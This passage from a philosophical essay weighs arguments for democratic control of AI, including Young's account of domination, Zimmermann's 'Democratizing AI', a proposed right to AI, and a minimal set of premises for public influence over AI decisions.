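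Explaining the rules did not by itself make people think the result was fairer. The table reassured people who saw that the others had wanted different things, but some who had been content with their share noticed that someone else had done badly. The chance to change the result raised perceived fairness across the board, even though only five groups (22 per cent) changed anything. Wielinga and Buijsman round the share that made no change to 80 per cent.

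They take the improvement as evidence that people value voice and benevolence, but also offer another interpretation. Participants may have approved of the procedure because, by trying other divisions, they discovered that the algorithm had already found the best one. That would mean they cared about the result after all.

The interviews support both interpretations. Seventeen participants said that exploring the alternatives had made them think the algorithm's division might be the best available. Others valued the conversation, including a man who said it felt fairer "because there's people behind the words". But an unchanged result does not always mean that a group thought it was best. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third member pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score, and the group kept the original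 division.

Lee and colleagues cannot separate the effect of having control from the effect of talking, because every group got both at the same stage. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the result. The stakes were a chocolate bar or a can of fizzy drink, and someone who has lost their benefits may be much harder to reassure.

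The more basic problem is that the researchers measured perceived fairness rather than fairness itself. People can think a rigged procedure is fair if the organisers hide the rigging, or think a fair one is rigged because they lost. Lee and colleagues note earlier findings that people judge a result as fairer when they get to express an opinion, even after the decision is final. A company could take this as a reason to hold hearings that change nothing. Some participants in the experiment who saw the table of scores also began to blame themselves instead of the algorithm for a bad result, which might benefit a company using such a system.

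Wielinga and Buijsman oppose sham hearings, since benevolence requires decision-makers to be willing to consider what people tell them. But the experiment cannot establish that requirement, which needs the moral premise that people are owed a real hearing and not just the feeling of having had one. The research is still useful to a defender who accepts that premise, because it suggests that people care about being heard and that publishing an explanation of an algorithm will not satisfy them.

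### Young on domination

The moral premise comes from Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), which argues that a good life includes developing and using one's abilities, and helping to decide what one does and under what conditions. Young defines oppression as institutional constraint on the first, and domination as institutional constraint on the second. People are dominated if others can determine the conditions of their action "without reciprocation", meaning without being subject to comparable influence in return.

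Young treated powerlessness as the most severe form of domination. A caseworker who has to follow a fraud-detection score they had no part in designing is dominated but not powerless, because they still have some power over other people. They can visit a claimant or stop a payment. The claimant is powerless, because they are subject to both the score and the caseworker and have power over nobody.

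Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to AI:

1. Domination is unjust.
2. The people who run some AI systems determine the conditions under which others act.
3. The others have no comparable influence over them.
4. Democratic governance would provide that influence.

Unlike the argument from results, this argument still holds if experts would decide better. A benevolent company that chose excellent rules for everyone's search results would still be choosing them alone. Wielinga and Buijsman also count results, but think a just procedure can sometimes matter more than the best outcome. They don't say how much worse the outcome may be. Most people would probably accept a slightly less accurate search engine in return for some say over it, but far fewer would accept the same trade for a system that detects strokes. The argument therefore supports different arrangements for different uses.

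The argument from domination also needs a threshold for how much influence counts as domination, which Wielinga and Buijsman admit is somewhat open. Landlords, supermarkets and people who publish popular recipes all affect the conditions under which others act. If any influence is enough, everyone dominates everyone else and the term is too broad to be useful. A sensible threshold would depend on how important the affected activity is and how easily people can escape the influence, which raises the same question about alternatives that was a problem for the argument from coercion.

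The most questionable step is Wielinga and Buijsman's claim that people may still be dominated by AI systems after an elected parliament has regulated those systems, because any law leaves important choices open. They imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output is watermarked. Passing that law would not mean that society had democratically decided that companies may replace their translators with AI.

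That is true, but parliaments leave most of life unregulated, often deliberately, because they think individuals and firms should make their own choices. If every important choice that a law leaves open needs a further democratic decision, then a publisher's decision to move its translation work to a cheaper country needs one too. Young would probably have welcomed that conclusion, since she also wanted democracy in workplaces. A defender who wants democratic control only of AI has to explain why a publisher dominates a translator by replacing them with software but not by replacing them with a cheaper translator.

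### Zimmermann's book

Zimmermann's *Democratizing AI* (Manchester University Press, August 2026) is the fullest attempt so far at a positive case. Most of its 264 pages contain Zimmermann's seven-chapter lead essay and responses by seven critics, whom Zimmermann answers at the end.

According to the publisher's account, Zimmermann starts from the claim that putting an AI system into use is a political act, because it shapes a future everyone shares. A small group makes these decisions, while the risks are spread widely across society. Zimmermann regards this imbalance as a "democratic legitimacy deficit" and proposes to correct it by combining regulation from above with participation from below.

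The gap between who decides and who bears the risk is real, but it also exists outside AI. Anyone who drives to work, for example, decides alone to expose pedestrians to danger. We control that risk by requiring a licence and insurance and making careless drivers pay for the harm they cause, rather than by voting on each journey. So the gap shows that a society needs some way to control the risk. A defender of democratic control must also show that the ordinary remedies are inadequate for AI, perhaps because the damage could exceed anything the company could pay, or because people disagree about what counts as damage.

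Zimmermann calls the position "risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism". "Moderate" suggests that results matter as well as procedure, and "risk-sensitive" suggests that the case for public control gets stronger as the danger increases. On that reading, the position avoids a weakness of each of the simpler arguments. It would not be refuted if experts got better results, and it would not require a citizens' panel for a low-risk tool such as a spelling checker. But it needs some way of comparing risks, and people disagree about how serious risks are. A parent and an investor, for example, may rate the danger of a chatbot for children very differently.

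One proposed measure is to give informed groups within the public the power to set the agenda. In an essay about the book's argument, Zimmermann lists questions that public debate tends to leave out, such as who funds the research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress. Zimmermann wants journalists and activists to act as "democratic intermediaries", who help create an informed public as well as speak for it. In a talk at the re:publica festival in May, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) also promised ways for communities to shape AI that go beyond voting and endless debate.

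Power over the agenda is valuable because an organiser who picks the questions can leave out the important ones, as OpenAI's grant programme showed. But the groups most eager to set an agenda may want things that most people don't. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and opponents of minarets used this power to get them banned. Journalists and activists are also unelected. A defender of agenda power should therefore let such groups raise a question, but leave the decision to a body with a better claim to represent everyone.

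Stronger unions for technology workers are another of the measures. Workers have leverage that most panels lack, because a company cannot easily train a model without them. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on an AI project for the US military, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2025 it dropped that promise. Employees can therefore change what a company does, but the change may not last without a binding agreement. Their interests can also differ from the public's. Many own shares in the company, and they might strike to stop a pause in development as readily as to demand one.

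Zimmermann also wants investment in publicly owned, open-source AI. An early example is Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Public ownership does not guarantee public control, but such a model gives people an alternative to private companies' systems, which reduces those companies' power over them even if they never vote on anything. Having an alternative does not help people who cannot choose which system others use on them.

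The critics come mostly from political philosophy and political theory. The table of contents lists Zimmermann's replies to Chiara Cordelli on "collective disempowerment", to Ritwik Agrawal and Thomas Christiano on representative democracy and the harms of AI, and to Nadia Urbinati on the plan to democratise agenda-setting. Allison Stanger writes about renovating democracy, Regina Kreide about how AI language systems are changing public debate, and Mathias Risse about different ways of making philosophical sense of AI.

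The publisher reports that Zimmermann defends the position against these critics but acknowledges deeper problems in capitalism, inequality and democratic fatigue, and a need for broader structural reforms. Each of these problems causes difficulties for the proposed measures. Investors can move their money to a country with weaker unions. Wealthier people find it easier to join the informed groups that would set the agenda. People who are tired of politics may ignore another invitation to take part. Christiano's division between aims and means also suggests an alternative, in which elected representatives set the aims for AI. If they can do this, a defender of Zimmermann's position has to explain what informed groups would add. These groups might notice harms that parties overlook, but a good parliamentary committee might notice them too.

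### A right to AI

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious argument that every individual and community affected by AI has a right to help shape and govern it. They model this on the "right to the city", which the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre proposed in 1968. He thought residents should shape their cities together rather than leave them to planners and property markets.

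Mushkani and colleagues want communities to have a "power right" over AI, which goes further than a right to an explanation or a right to contest a decision. Those rights mostly protect individuals after a system has dealt with them. Legal philosophers use "power" for the ability to change people's rights and duties, as someone does by making a will. A community with a power right could change what a company is allowed to do, which it could not do with only a right to send in comments. Government control is not the highest of the four levels of participation in their scheme, which fits their view that communities themselves should govern AI.

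Proponents give four reasons for a right to democratic control of AI. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and minorities need protection from systems trained mostly on other people's data. People must also be able to form their own views when AI filters so much of what they read. Finally, the public produced much of the data companies train AI on, so it should own and manage that data collectively.

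The argument about data doesn't show that contributing to an AI system entitles people to control it. Farmers who grow a bakery's wheat don't get a vote on its recipes, because the bakery pays them instead. If AI companies took people's writing without permission or payment, those people have a complaint, but compensation might settle it. The argument would also give little power to someone who has written almost nothing online, however badly an AI system harms them.

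Mushkani and colleagues also argue that AI has become infrastructure, like electricity or schools. They define infrastructure by its wide impact, its essential role in daily life and its need for collective management. Calling AI infrastructure therefore cannot persuade a sceptic who doubts that it needs collective management. AI's wide impact and essential role do give a reason to regulate it. But private companies run many electricity networks under public regulators, so that reason doesn't by itself show that communities have a right to govern AI.

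### Premises to avoid

Several other premises are common in the case for democratic control, and a defender is better off without them:

- The public is united against the technology companies. Some deaf people rely on automatic captions, and some human captioners have lost work to them. Both groups belong to the public, and a policy on captioning software will disappoint one of them.
- Participation ends injustice. Even Wielinga and Buijsman doubt that majority voting is enough. A defender can say that excluding people is one injustice among others, and that including them removes that one.
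- Every decision needs a vote. If a company makes 1,000 significant design decisions a year, giving each one a five-day jury of 18 people would use up 90,000 days of people's time. The public can delegate instead. The British government still sets the inflation target that the Bank of England has to aim for, and Parliament could take back control of interest rates.
- The people who run AI companies are greedy or malicious. Some may be, but an argument that depends on this fails as soon as a company appoints better managers. The objection to unaccountable power is that everyone else has to hope the managers are good.
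- AI is uniquely dangerous to democracy, so it needs democratic control when other industries do not. This is AI exceptionalism again, with the opposite conclusion. Banks, drug companies and broadcasters also have power over people who never chose them, and a defender should apply the same test to all of them.

### The weakest premises that will do

A defender can give up all of these and still have an argument:

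1. Some decisions about AI have serious effects on people who cannot reasonably avoid them.
2. Some of these decisions involve choices between values that expertise alone cannot settle.
3. People who have to live with such a decision are entitled, as equals, to an effective way of influencing it and getting it changed.
4. In some cases they do not have one now.
5. In at least some of those cases, giving them one would not make the decisions so much worse that the harm outweighs the benefit of including them.

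These premises support democratic control of some decisions about AI, but they don't establish which ones. They don't require a wise or united public, a vote for everyone affected, or citizens' panels in particular. A city council that really examined its fraud-detection model and could withdraw it might be enough. The premises are also compatible with Himmelreich's denial that AI as such needs democratic legitimation, because they base the need for democratic control on how a decision affects people, not on the technology behind it.

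The entitlement to influence is the argument's main moral premise. Someone who judges political arrangements purely by their results will reject it, and no experiment could prove them wrong. The best argument for it is that when knowledge cannot settle a question, whoever imposes an answer on others is treating their own values as more important than other people's. A benefits office does this when it decides how many innocent people it may investigate to catch one fraudster, because better statistics would not settle that question.

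Equality alone is not enough to justify democratic control, however. Estlund has pointed out that tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, because it gives nobody's opinion more weight than anyone else's. Yet hardly anyone would let a coin decide whether the police may use facial recognition. We want people's reasons to affect the result, and we expect this to produce better decisions than chance would. The argument therefore also needs a claim about results. This claim is much weaker than saying that the public decides better than experts, but it still needs evidence, and citizens' juries provide some.

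The fraud-detection model fits all five premises fairly well if officials chose it without asking the council. Claimants cannot go to a different benefits office, the choice of whom to investigate involves values, and a review by the council would cost little. The shopping assistant does not fit the premises as long as people can easily buy their meat elsewhere.

Training the most powerful models is harder to classify. If these models could cause a disaster, nobody can avoid the risk by declining to use them, and no expert can say how much danger the rest of us should accept in return for new medicines. Without a general US law on such models, Americans have little influence over the companies that train many of them, and people in most other countries have even less. The doubtful premise is that including the public would not do too much harm. Someone who thinks a few months' delay would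 let a dictatorship take a decisive lead will reject it, and defenders of democratic control have to answer with evidence about how long including the public would take and how much a short lead matters.
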